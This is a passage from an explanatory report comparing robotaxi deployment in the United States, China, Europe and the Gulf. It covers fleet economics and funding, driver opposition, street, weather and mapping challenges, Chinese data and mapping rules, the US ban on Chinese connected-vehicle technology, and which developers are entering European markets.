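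Pony.ai could break even on each robotaxi and still be far from breaking even as a company. If each car made a profit of $25 a day after its own running costs, about half of what a Shenzhen car takes in, the company would need around 33,000 cars to cover its quarterly operating expenses, 12 times its fleet at the end of September. Income from trucks and other products would reduce that number, but the estimate assumes that research spending stays flat while the fleet grows.

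Pony.ai is trying to grow by having partners buy the cars. It earns money from selling the vehicles, licensing its software and helping to run the service. Fare revenue rose by almost 400% in the year to the third quarter, but the company does not separate it from car sales in its robotaxi revenue. The arrangement moves the cost of the fleet to partners but does not increase demand for rides, and 虎嗅网 warns that a partner who cannot fill its cars with passengers will not buy more.

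WeRide's revenue rose by 88% to 322 million yuan (about $48 million) in the third quarter of 2026, but the company was still losing money, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

### Who pays for the losses

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, roughly $13 billion of it from its parent, Alphabet. The Next Web puts its valuation at $110 billion and Quartz at $126 billion. The figures differ by the amount raised, so they are probably the valuations before and after the investment. The amount raised equals about 45 years of Waymo's revenue at February's rate. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of its other ventures, so the size of Waymo's losses is not public.

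Chinese companies have much less money. Pony.ai raised HK$6.45 billion (about $830 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in November 2025, but its shares soon fell nearly 30% below the offer price, and both Pony.ai and WeRide raised less than they had hoped (Caixin Global, 2025). At the end of September 2026, Pony.ai had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets, enough to last more than three and a half years if it kept using about $78 million a quarter. Apollo Go depends less on outside investors because Baidu can fund it from its other businesses.

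In Europe, Wayve raised $1.05 billion in 2024, but it develops software for carmakers as well as for robotaxis. Verne, which runs the Zagreb service with Pony.ai, grew out of a project that received a grant of almost €180 million from EU recovery funds. Neither company has funding on the scale that Alphabet can provide. Developing the software and then running a fleet at a loss takes billions, and until recently almost all investors willing to provide that much backed American companies.

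### How much demand there is

Robotaxis still have a small share of the market, even where they are common. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used one with a driver. The robotaxi users were mostly younger and more educated. Waymo can therefore grow a lot by taking customers from Uber and Lyft before it has to persuade people to give up their own cars.

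China has a far larger market by number of rides. Its transport ministry recorded roughly a billion ride-hailing orders a month in 2024. Robotaxis would provide less than half a percent of that total, even on the high estimate of 900,000 rides a week. Demand clearly isn't holding back Chinese fleets, but low fares make that demand harder to profit from.

In Europe, a robotaxi also has to compete with good public transport. Germany's national ticket costs €63 a month in 2026 and covers local and regional trains, trams and buses nationwide. That is less than four average Waymo rides in San Francisco. Some European projects, including the Oslo trial and WeRide's service near Zurich, avoid this competition by working with public transport organisations. These partners can bring passengers and subsidies, but they may want fares closer to a bus ticket than to a taxi ride.

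Taxi licensing is another difficulty. In Germany, private-hire cars generally have to return to base after a trip unless they already have another booking. The rule protects taxis by making their rivals drive empty, and it would also apply to a robotaxi with a private-hire licence. Spanish law sets a target of no more than one private-hire licence for every 30 taxis, so a newcomer may have to buy or share existing licences. Britain's new permits avoid these restrictions by replacing the ordinary taxi and private-hire rules.

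London has more than 90,000 licensed private-hire vehicles, so demand there could easily support a robotaxi fleet of Waymo's size. Public transport and licensing make some European cities less profitable, but they don't convincingly explain why London had no robotaxi service until September 2026.

### Opposition from drivers and unions

Robotaxi companies save money by not paying drivers, so opposition is strongest among drivers. Some evidence suggests that robotaxis have already hurt them, but it is not conclusive.

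Gridwise (2026) compared five American metropolitan areas that have robotaxis with the rest of the country. Human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% in those cities in the fourth quarter of 2025 and by 2.6% nationally. Hourly pay fell in three of the five cities but rose nationally. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports later data from Los Angeles showing that drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

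Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says the company's drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money", partly because it is recruiting fewer of them. The claims could both be true, because drivers can earn more per hour and still take home less if they work fewer hours.

Robotaxis may also be costing Uber and Lyft money, if the companies are paying more to keep their drivers. Gridwise found that, in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, the share of each fare that the two companies keep fell by 17.6% in robotaxi cities but rose by 6.9% nationally. Bonuses per trip rose by 186% in those cities, compared with 41% nationally. Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

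Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants. The union also wants a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the airport, limits on fleet size and more public data. It admits that it has no overall figures for lost income, only members' accounts and screenshots, and that higher petrol and insurance costs may explain part of the loss.

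The proposed fee would add only 3–6% to a $17 ride, so it would hardly slow Waymo down. An airport ban would hurt the company more, because airports provide a steady supply of passengers. But Georgia law broadly permits self-driving cars, so the city cannot grant everything the union wants. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers.

Taxi drivers and unions had more success in New York, where they helped to defeat Governor Hochul's proposal in February 2026. Waymo needed a change in the law there, but in Atlanta it can keep expanding while drivers campaign for the change they need.

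The best-known protest in China came from Wuhan in the summer of 2024, when a taxi company with 159 licensed cars asked the authorities to limit Apollo Go. Its petition, which complained that robotaxis were taking work from people at the bottom of society, spread widely online. The city did not stop Apollo Go's expansion. Chinese drivers cannot form independent unions, so they have few ways to turn public sympathy into pressure on a city government that wants the industry. Officials still have reason to worry about unrest, because ride-hailing is a common fallback for people who lose other jobs.

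Robotaxis are so rare in Europe that drivers there have not yet lost much work to them. When the British government brought forward its pilot permits in 2025, the GMB union said that ministers had to consider the social effects, including lost work, but the government went ahead.

European taxi drivers have forced bigger concessions. After a strike in Barcelona in January 2019, the Catalan government required passengers to book private-hire cars at least 15 minutes in advance, and Uber and Cabify suspended their services in the city. A similar rule would make robotaxis useless for most short trips. Barcelona's taxi drivers won the 2019 rule against services that still employed drivers, so they would probably fight at least as hard against robotaxis.

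## Roads, maps, weather and connections

Streets, weather and maps affect which city a company enters first and how long it needs to prepare. They explain much less of the gap between continents, although people often attribute it to difficult European streets. London's first robotaxis arrived years after those in Phoenix, even though London is one of the world's largest ride-hailing markets and its drivers earn American-level wages.

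### What makes a street hard for a computer

A wide road with clear markings and traffic lights is easy for a self-driving car because the rules determine who goes first. Streets get harder the more the car has to guess what other people will do.

An unprotected turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. If the turn takes five seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. The system has to detect cars at least that far away, often past a van waiting to turn, and predict whether the other driver will slow down.

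On narrow two-way streets, parked cars may leave room for only one vehicle, so one has to pull in or reverse. Human drivers settle who gives way with a wave or a flash of the headlights. In The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), a black-cab driver described two automated cars that met on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge and were stuck until their safety drivers took over.

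Cyclists and scooter riders are small, squeeze between lanes and sometimes ride against the traffic. Where lane markings have worn away, a self-driving car also has to work out how many lines of traffic there are. Pedestrians in Britain are allowed to cross most roads wherever they like, and Steve McNamara of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association called this "a national hobby" in an interview with Euronews (2026). In central London, a self-driving car has to predict which people near the kerb will step out, because it would hardly move if it stopped for all of them and could kill somebody if it assumed they would all wait.

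| City | Streets | Weather | Paid driverless rides since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Wide, mostly on a grid | Dry, with extreme heat and dust storms | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Dense and steep, with streetcars | Fog and winter rain | June 2022 |
| Wuhan | Wide main roads, many scooters | Heavy summer rain, occasional snow | August 2022 |
| London | Narrow old streets, roundabouts, crossings without lights | Frequent rain, little snow | Not yet |
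| Munich | Old centre, broad boulevards, trams, many cyclists | Regular winter snow | Not yet |

Phoenix came first, as the theory predicts. But despite Wuhan's scooters, Baidu began charging for driverless rides there only two months after Cruise did in San Francisco, although both services started small.

### Preparing for a new city

Much of the preparation involves learning local rules and oddities. In San Francisco, cars may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped beside certain marked boarding areas, so Waymo added those areas to its map (Waymo, 2020). In Los Angeles, Waymo used recordings of shop mannequins on the pavement to prepare its software for objects that look like pedestrians.

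To prepare for London, Waymo tested on a closed course, had staff drive tens of thousands of miles manually and trained its software in a simulated version of the city. It then let the system drive with specialists at the wheel, according to Waymo's *Autonomous driving in London* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that Waymo was training 24 cars on zebra crossings and the medieval street layout. Euronews reported that some residents complained in June about mapping cars noisily shunting back and forth.

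Waymo plans the same sequence in Munich, starting with mapping in autumn 2026 and opening a public service towards the end of 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, adapting an established system to a European city will delay service by a little over a year, which is short compared with the six years since Waymo opened in Phoenix.

### Snow and heavy rain

Snow hides lane markings, and the banks left by ploughs make streets narrower. Flakes and spray scatter the laser light from lidar, and dirt or ice can cover a camera. Radar copes better but gives a coarser picture. A car also needs far more room to stop. From a speed *v*, the braking distance is

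*v*² / (2 × *μ* × *g*)

where *μ* is the grip between tyre and road and *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²). At 50 km/h, this gives about 12 metres on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.8), 49 metres on packed snow (0.2) and 98 metres on ice (0.1). A system that misjudges the surface can therefore make a sensible plan that the tyres cannot carry out.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the changes the company made for winter. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car shares what it finds with the rest of the city's fleet.

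Denver is the first real test of driverless service in a snowy city with public passengers. It gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say whether its cars would carry passengers while it was snowing. The company also had little local practice in snow, because the previous winter was Denver's hottest and driest in nearly a century, Westword reported.

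Operators can pause service during storms, as Waymo has done in several southern US cities because of flooding. Bad weather therefore reduces the hours of service without preventing a launch, although a taxi service that stops when it snows is less useful in Munich than in London, where it snows less. The limits are more formal under European law, because the authority that approves a self-driving system also approves its weather restrictions.

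### How companies make detailed maps

Most robotaxis use a high-definition map, which records kerbs, lanes, signs and traffic lights. According to *High-Precision Maps* (Qiu, 2022), the positions of these features are accurate relative to one another to within about 20 centimetres, compared with about ten metres for ordinary navigation maps.

To make a map, Waymo's staff first drive a car down every street, using its lidar to build a three-dimensional picture. The company adds speed limits, lane lines and signals, checks the result and sends it to the fleet. The cars can then focus on moving objects. The map also shows things a car cannot see, such as a stop sign facing a driver on a side street.

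Keeping the map current is harder than making it. In 2022 the main Chinese suppliers updated their maps only once a quarter, while the carmaker Xpeng wanted daily updates for cities. Qiu calculates that 100 survey cars, each recording 100 km a day, would need 16 days to cover China's 160,000 km of expressways once. Each survey car cost from several hundred thousand to over a million yuan, excluding wages and data processing.

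A robotaxi company can keep its maps current more easily, because its own cars resurvey the city as they drive. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter in zones that cover roughly 1,840 square miles. If those zones have 20 miles of street per square mile, a Waymo passes along the average street about 15 times a day. The cars compare their sensor data with the map and upload any differences, and staff check some of the changes.

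Surveying an area's roads for the first time is a bigger obstacle than keeping the map up to date, because a company has to pay for the survey before it earns any fares there. In *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues at Nuro (2024) explain that this slows expansion and that areas with little traffic may never repay the cost. They also found that most features outside construction sites stay the same for months or years, so maps go out of date more slowly than critics once feared.

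Freeways are an exception. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, points out that roadworks can make last week's map wrong overnight, and that a truck on a freeway often has no other route. The vehicle then has to interpret the cones without an accurate map, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do in 2026.

### Driving with less of a map

Newer systems rely less on the stored map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as another input alongside the sensors, most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Other companies want the car to draw its own map as it drives. Tesla rejects high-definition maps, and Wayve designed its system to work without them. Most advanced driver-assistance systems in China now work this way, according to *Autonomous Driving Map*, a 2025 industry report.

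A driverless car needs more certainty than an assistance system does, and the research is less advanced than the marketing suggests. *Driver2Map* (2026), which combines camera images with satellite pictures and an ordinary map, reports that methods for building detailed maps while driving are still laboratory prototypes. Nuro tested giving its software an old map together with live sensor data. The software handled small changes, such as a moved kerb, but had difficulty with rebuilt intersections, probably because the old map had been right so often that the software relied on it too much.

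Wayve, which does not rely on detailed maps, was the first to open a service in London, but its cars there still have a person behind the wheel. This suggests that the need for detailed maps is not the only thing holding Europe back.

### China's mapping licences

Chinese law may treat a car that records a street as surveying it. The law covers collecting, storing, sending and processing coordinates, images and lidar data about the car's surroundings. A company needs a special licence to make navigation maps, and no company with foreign investment can get one, even as a joint venture, according to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations*. The data must stay in China unless the authorities approve their export.

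Some companies used to satisfy the rules by partnering with a licence holder in name only. The lawyers Duan, Wang and Zuo explain that a ministry notice of July 2024 ended this practice. Cars must now send data for navigation and mapping directly to the licensed company, and nobody else may access it.

A company that drops detailed maps may still be handling map data if it sends camera images back to train its software. In October 2024, China's Ministry of State Security said a foreign company had used self-driving research with a licensed Chinese partner as cover for illegal surveying. Both companies faced legal consequences.

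Chinese operators have to follow the licensing rules too. Under Nanjing's draft map rules (2026), a licensed company must get each map approved before use, and the approval lasts two years. Ordinary cars may supply updates, but the licensed company must verify them first. The licensing rules add work and favour Baidu, which is both a major map company and a robotaxi operator, but they have not stopped Chinese fleets from growing. Their main effect is to make foreign operators depend on a Chinese partner for mapping, which Waymo does itself in the United States.

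### Roadside sensors and networked signals

China is also trying to supply cars with information from roadside sensors. In July 2024 the industry ministry and four other departments chose 20 cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan, to test what they call "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cameras, lidar and radar at the roadside record traffic, and a nearby computer turns the recordings into a list of objects with their speeds and directions. The system then sends this information to vehicles, according to GII Korea's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration C-V2X Industry*. It could alert a car to a cyclist approaching from behind a building, or to a red light hidden by a lorry.

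Caixin Global's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Paves the Way for Intelligent Driving* (2024) reports that proposed investment in China's vehicle-road-cloud projects was expected to exceed 600 billion yuan (about $84 billion) by the end of that year. Nanjing planned to upgrade 3,700 intersections by 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024). An industry source told EyeShenzhen (2024) that the hardware costs 1–2 million yuan per kilometre. At that price, equipping all 5.4 million kilometres of Chinese road would cost 5.4–10.8 trillion yuan. The figure of 2.7 trillion yuan in Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* works out to 500,000 yuan per kilometre, half the industry source's lower figure.

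These are proposals and estimates. Beijing invited bids for one project worth nearly 10 billion yuan, but few other cities can finance work on that scale, according to Global Neighbours' *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China's Road Connectivity Plan*. Carmakers have been "not very active" in the programme, according to a Chinese business newspaper quoted in All About Industries' *China*. In January 2026 China was still drafting a common standard for grading the roadside equipment, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), although the agency listed ten functions as ready for wide use, including traffic-light information.

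The leading Chinese operators do not seem to depend on the roadside network. In 2021 Baidu and Tsinghua University announced tests in which cars drove using roadside sensors alone, but Baidu's RT6 carries its own cameras and lidar. Pony.ai in Zagreb, WeRide in Abu Dhabi and Apollo Go in Dubai all operate outside the Chinese programme. The network can make a robotaxi's driving smoother or safer, but the car still needs a full set of sensors to get past junctions where the roadside equipment is missing or broken.

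American companies put all their equipment in the car, so they can enter a city without waiting for it to install any. At current prices, equipping one kilometre of Chinese road with sensors costs $140,000–280,000, about the price of one Waymo Jaguar or five to ten RT6s. Roadside sensors may still be worthwhile where thousands of vehicles of every kind use them, but they are a very expensive way to help a few hundred robotaxis.

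Europe has concentrated on sending cars simpler messages. Since 2016 the C-Roads partnership of governments and road operators has worked on common standards for warning cars about roadworks, accidents and signal changes. Hamburg has fitted a test route of about nine kilometres with connected traffic lights. In 2019 EU governments rejected a proposed law on connected vehicles after a dispute over whether it favoured short-range Wi-Fi over mobile networks. The rejection slowed work on a common European system, but it cannot have delayed robotaxis much, since Waymo and Pony.ai built their services without one.

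### Mobile coverage, charging and depots

A driverless car steers with the computer on board, but it needs a mobile connection to receive orders, get new maps and reach remote assistance. Coverage in large cities is usually good enough in all three regions. Connections are less reliable in tunnels and underground car parks, and when networks are overloaded. During the stoppage in Wuhan, help did not reach passengers.

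Some laws require self-driving cars to stop operating when a connection fails. Germany requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if it loses its connection to the technical supervisor, and Shanghai requires companies to suspend operations if their data feed to the city fails. Operators in both places therefore have good reason not to serve areas with patchy coverage.

Charging and parking become constraints only as a fleet grows. Waymo's cars average about 230 km a day, and each uses about 70 kWh to do so, assuming 0.3 kWh per kilometre including the computer's use. A depot that charges 200 of them over eight hours needs about 1.7 megawatts, as much as a dozen 150-kilowatt fast chargers. At 30 square metres per car, including room to move, it needs 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. A London fleet the size of Waymo's in the Bay Area would need six such depots.

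Sites for large charging depots will be hard to find in London. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in parts of west London could wait years for a grid connection, and a large depot may face the same wait. Sites further out are cheaper, but cars based there would drive more miles without passengers. Waymo plans several service centres across the city. These constraints do not explain London's late start, because Uber and Wayve opened there with 15 cars, few enough to charge almost anywhere.

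### Are Europe's old cities the main obstacle?

Old streets cause trouble for driverless taxis, as the stand-off near Tower Bridge showed, and the headline of Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis* (August 2026) calls Europe's old cities the biggest hurdle for them. But London's reputation as a hard place to drive is partly exaggerated. The Irish Times mentions that just over half of driving tests there are failed, but so are about half in Britain as a whole.

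San Francisco gives a rough idea of how much delay difficult streets can cause. Waymo began charging for driverless rides there less than three years after it did in Phoenix, and some of that time went on permits. By December 2026, Europe was more than six years behind Phoenix. London's streets may well be harder than San Francisco's, but they would have to add more than twice as many years of work to explain the whole gap. In China, driverless cars already share the road with many scooters in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

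The London cars also have a legal reason to keep their drivers. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a driver. Britain opened a separate route for driverless permits in May, but Uber and Wayve did not use it. They may have judged that their system was not ready for London's streets, so the licence may not fully explain why the cars have drivers. Waymo, which has far more driverless experience, had planned to start commercial service in London in September. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) reports that the government had not issued any driverless permits by the middle of that month.

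Zagreb, which has trams and a medieval upper town, got driverless rides before any newer or more spacious European city. The service is too small to prove that the cars can handle every old street, but it shows that a company can begin in an old city by choosing its roads and passengers carefully.

Europe's old, narrow streets are more likely to determine which districts get robotaxis last than to explain why Europe is behind. Companies can start where the roads are easier, as Waymo did in a Phoenix suburb. Berlin has broad avenues, and Germany has allowed driverless services since 2021, yet nobody has opened one to the public there.

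## Which companies may enter which markets

The United States bans Chinese companies from running robotaxi services, and China's rules on maps and data make it impractical for American companies to run them there. American and Chinese operators that want to expand abroad therefore compete mainly in Europe and the Gulf.

### The American rule on Chinese technology

The American market used to be open to Chinese developers. Pony.ai started in California in 2016, and WeRide received permits to test with passengers there as late as August 2024. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that closes the market to Chinese and Russian companies in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Connected Vehicles Final Rule* gives the dates.

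| What the rule bans | From |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies selling internet-connected cars or running robotaxi services with them | Model year 2027 |
| Any company importing or selling cars with Chinese software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese connectivity hardware, such as mobile modems | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

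The legal text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), counts a company as Chinese if it is headquartered in China or controlled by Chinese owners. Fitting a driving system to a car counts as manufacturing, so the ban also covers a software company like Pony.ai that gets its cars from others. Switching to American software would not exempt such a company from the ban on services, which depends on who controls the company.

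The rule does not apply to Chinese driver assistance at Level 2 or below, or to vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), including heavy trucks. Lidar, radar and cameras do not count as connectivity hardware. Waymo can therefore import the body of its Ojai van from China and add its own driving system, provided the body comes with no banned software or modem.

*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with the security services, which could allow China to collect sensitive data from cars or take control of them remotely. Both risks are greater with a robotaxi than with most private cars, because it films the streets all day and takes instructions from a central server. The argument is about what the Chinese state could make a company do, so a company's clean record in other countries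 would not answer it.

### Turning the rule into law

A future administration could repeal the rule, so Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, want to put it into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved their Connected Vehicle Security Act by voice vote on 22 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

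The main dispute was over the bill's ownership limit, which would bar companies that are more than 15% Chinese-owned from selling cars in the United States. Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which has factories in Alabama and South Carolina. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the full Senate would not pass a bill with such a strict limit. Senator Rand Paul held up the bill over Mercedes in late September, as Cappelletti and Tang (2026) report in *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*.

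The sponsors and their allies in the House announced an agreement on 3 December (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The deal is in principle, and neither chamber has passed the bill (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). The House may take it up in the week of 7 December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

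EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the latest House version keeps the rule's main dates, adds Iran and North Korea, and extends the hardware ban to some battery electronics. The Commerce Department considered regulating battery systems in 2024 but decided against it. The ban would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required it, although headlines call the ban permanent.

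President Trump's position on Chinese carmakers is unclear. In January and again in September he said he would welcome those that built factories in the United States. Under the current rule, a U.S. factory would not be enough for a carmaker to enter the market, because the company would still be Chinese.

The bill would change little for Pony.ai and WeRide at first, since the rule already keeps them out. Waymo may have more to lose, because from 1 January 2027 the House version would bar imports of vehicles mainly designed or manufactured in China. That could cut off Waymo's supply of Ojai vans unless the company obtained a waiver or the final text made an exception. The security case for barring these vans is weaker, because Waymo's own software drives them. But the sponsors also want to protect American factories from subsidised competition, which a ban on Chinese car bodies would do.

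### China's data rules and Tesla's workarounds

China restricts what any self-driving car may record and where the recordings may go, but it does not single out American robotaxi companies in the same way. Rules in force since October 2021 classify video of a car's surroundings as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. A robotaxi films faces and number plates on almost every street, so the rules cover much of the data its developer needs to train the software. Foreign companies also need a Chinese partner for mapping.

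Tesla shows how far an American company can get under these rules. In 2021, after the Chinese military barred its cars from some sites, Tesla set up a data centre in China to store information from cars sold there. It also uses maps from Baidu. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built cars among those that met data-security requirements, and in February 2025 Tesla released driver assistance for city streets in China.

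Training the system was still difficult. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla export its video and that the US government would not let it train the software in China. Tesla therefore trained it partly on publicly available videos of Chinese roads. That November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla had only partial approval for the system in China.

All this was for a Level 2 system. Tesla also has a large factory in Shanghai, which gives Chinese officials a reason to accommodate it. Waymo has nothing comparable to offer. It registered a subsidiary in Shanghai in 2018 but has never opened a service in China. Even with every permit, Waymo would struggle to make money there, because replacing a Chinese driver saves too little in wages to pay for one of its Jaguars.

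### Who is entering Europe

European governments have not imposed a similar ban on Chinese robotaxis. The table shows the main projects in early December 2026.

| Companies | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, Uber and Verne | Zagreb | Serving passengers, some without a safety driver |
| Pony.ai and Uber | Four unnamed cities | Announced |
| Pony.ai, Stellantis and Bolt | Luxembourg | Testing |
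| Baidu with Uber and Lyft | London | Testing with safety drivers |
| Baidu and PostBus | Eastern Switzerland | Testing |
| Momenta and Uber | Munich | Testing with selected passengers and safety drivers |
| Waymo | London | Testing with specialists at the wheel |
| Waymo | Munich | Announced, with mapping first |
| Wayve and Uber | London | Serving passengers with a person at the wheel |
| Volkswagen's Moia | Hamburg and Oslo | Testing with safety drivers |

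The largest plan, for more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, is also the least definite. Pony AI's *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026) announces about 200 times as many cars as now run in Zagreb. New Mobility News' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026) reports that the companies have given no timetable and will need approval in each market. They also need someone to buy the cars, because The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* describes an arrangement in which Pony.ai supplies the technology, Uber finds the customers, and local partners own and run the fleets.

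Baidu is testing its RT6 cars in Brent, a London borough with both urban and suburban roads. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu and FreeNow, a taxi app that Lyft owns, plan to offer public rides from 2027. In Switzerland Baidu is working with PostBus, the national bus company, which plans a fleet of up to 25 cars and a public service by early 2027.

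Since 18 November, Uber has offered rides in Munich in cars from the Chinese developer Momenta. *Uber und Momenta starten Robotaxi-Pilot in München* (Schock, 2026) reports that the rides are free, run between fixed stops in the north of the city and always have a safety driver on board. Uber selects the riders from customers who register.

Uber is a partner in half of these projects. It sold its own self-driving division in 2020 and now works with almost any developer that can supply cars. This has made Uber, an American company, the main sales channel in Europe for Chinese systems that it could not use in the United States.

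### The Gulf as a test of cost and political will

Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh got robotaxis before many other cities, even though they have few developers of their own and their taxi drivers earn little. This suggests that saving wages is not the main factor in where robotaxis are deployed.

WeRide began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi with safety staff on board in 2021. In November 2025 it started commercial driverless rides there with Uber, ten months before Zagreb's first driverless rides for invited passengers. Apollo Go now runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai. In Riyadh, WeRide and Uber began a pilot in July 2025 and opened it to the public that October, with safety staff on board. The Riyadh service's current status is less certain, because the Chinese news site 凤凰网 did not include the city in its recent list of WeRide's robotaxi services abroad.

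WeRide has about 600 robotaxis in the region. If nearly all of them are in the United Arab Emirates, which has about 11 million people, the country has roughly 55 per million residents, five times the American rate.

Suppose a Dubai taxi driver earns $1,000 for 300 hours of work a month, or $3.33 an hour. With the same assumptions about speed and vehicle life as for other cities, the saved wages would cover at most $50,000 of a robotaxi's extra costs over its lifetime. The equivalent limit in London is about $255,000, yet London has no driverless service.

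Political will explains Dubai's robotaxis better than its roads and weather do. In 2016 the city's ruler set a target for a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030. The Roads and Transport Authority manages the roads, regulates taxis and issues the permits, so a company doesn't have to win over a separate taxi regulator. Organised opposition is unlikely because most taxi drivers are migrant workers and the Emirates do not allow trade unions. Wide modern roads and dry weather help, but Phoenix has them too, and many Gulf cities with similar roads have no robotaxis.

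Cost still matters. The Gulf services mostly use cheap Chinese cars, and a fleet of Waymo's Jaguars would cost far more than it saved in wages. WeRide's foreign services have a quarter of its robotaxis but bring in over 90% of its robotaxi revenue, at least 27 times as much per car as its services in China. Passengers can hardly be paying fares that high, so much of the money probably comes from selling cars and services to local partners.

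A determined government can therefore start an early service even where driverless cars save little on wages. There is not yet evidence from the Gulf that such a service can grow large on fares alone.

### The European debate over Chinese cars

European critics worry about data and the remote control of vehicles. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that the company could reach the bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection used for updates. In theory, Yutong could have stopped the bus. Ruter found no sign that it had done so, and the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

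A robotaxi's developer needs access to the car to update its software, provide remote assistance and collect recordings for improving the system. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in 18 critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. If the EU used those powers against Chinese driving systems, most current robotaxi projects in its member states would need different driving systems.

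The case for Chinese suppliers is that they are ready now and their cars are cheap. Pony.ai supplied the technology for the first driverless robotaxi rides in Europe. Even with the highest EU tariff on Chinese-made electric cars, about 45%, an RT6 would cost around $41,000, a third of the estimated cost of Waymo's Ojai. Excluding Chinese companies would also make Europe more dependent on American ones, at least until European developers had larger fleets.

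Local ownership solves only part of the problem. Verne can keep passenger records in Croatia and employ Croatian staff, but it cannot maintain Pony.ai's software if Pony.ai withdraws or governments ban it. The risk is small with ten cars in one city, but with 2,000 cars in five cities, a foreign government could disrupt transport in all five at once. European governments would do better to set conditions before fleets reach that size, including local data storage, independent checks of software updates and a way to cut off remote access. Cities could also use more than one supplier.

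### Why Europe has few large operators of its own

In the 2010s the French companies Navya and EasyMile were already selling driverless minibuses to cities around the world. The minibuses ran slowly on short fixed routes and never developed into taxi services.

The carmakers had the money to go further but less reason to, because their main business is selling cars to private owners, and driver assistance brings in revenue years before a robotaxi does. Volkswagen and Ford backed the American robotaxi developer Argo AI but shut it down in 2022. The same year, the German supplier Bosch bought Five, a British self-driving start-up, to strengthen its work on driver assistance. Europe also has no company like Alphabet or Baidu that can use profits from internet advertising to cover robotaxi losses for a decade.

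Verne shows how hard it is to build a robotaxi service with only domestic technology. In 2024 it unveiled its own two-seat robotaxi, with a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye. But its service in Zagreb opened with driving software from the Chinese company Pony.ai, and will rely on it for now. Yicai Global's *Pony AI, Uber, and Verne Ally on Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service* reports that the partners eventually want thousands of cars.

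Volkswagen is still in the self-driving business. Its subsidiary Moia offers transport companies an electric van and the software to manage a fleet, and in 2025 Volkswagen agreed to supply Uber with thousands of these vans for American cities over ten years, starting with Los Angeles. The American rule that blocks Chinese companies does not prevent this deal. But Moia's driving system also comes from Mobileye, so even Europe's largest carmaker relies on a foreign developer for the hardest part of the technology.

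Wayve is the clearest exception, because it develops its own driving software in Britain. It also licenses that software to carmakers, including Nissan, which plans to use it for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year. That would give Wayve income and put its software on the road without requiring it to own a taxi fleet.

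## The record of missed forecasts

Since 2012, companies and governments have repeatedly given dates by which self-driving cars would be on sale or carrying the public. Most of those dates have passed without the promised cars. How badly a forecast failed depends on what counts as success, so this section begins with the scoring rule.

### The scoring rule

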